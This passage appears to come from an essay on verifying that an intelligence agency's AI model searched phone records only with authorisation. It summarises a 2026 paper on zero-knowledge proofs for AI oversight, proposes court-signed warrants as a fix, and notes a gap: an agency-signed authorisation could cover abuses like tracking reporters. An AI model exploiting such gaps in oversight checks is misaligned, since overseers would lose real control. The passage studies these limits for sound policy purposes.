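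Purpose often depends on a judgement that no computer at the agency can make, such as a court's decision to grant a warrant. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs can't, in general, cover checks that rely on outside judgements. One of their examples is a doctor's opinion on secret medical records. To confirm the opinion, a verifier would have to ask the doctor about the records, which would require knowing what was in them.

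They also found that this problem can be avoided if the doctor digitally signs each opinion. The holder of the records can then prove that a genuine opinion exists without revealing the opinion or the records.

Courts could sign warrants in the same way. The agency could then prove that a signed warrant covered every phone number the model looked up, without revealing the numbers or the cases. This would suit a rule that allows such searches only with a warrant. Foreign intelligence work often doesn't need a court warrant, so an official at the agency might have to sign the authorisation instead. The proofs would still be valid even if that official had ordered the agency to track reporters.
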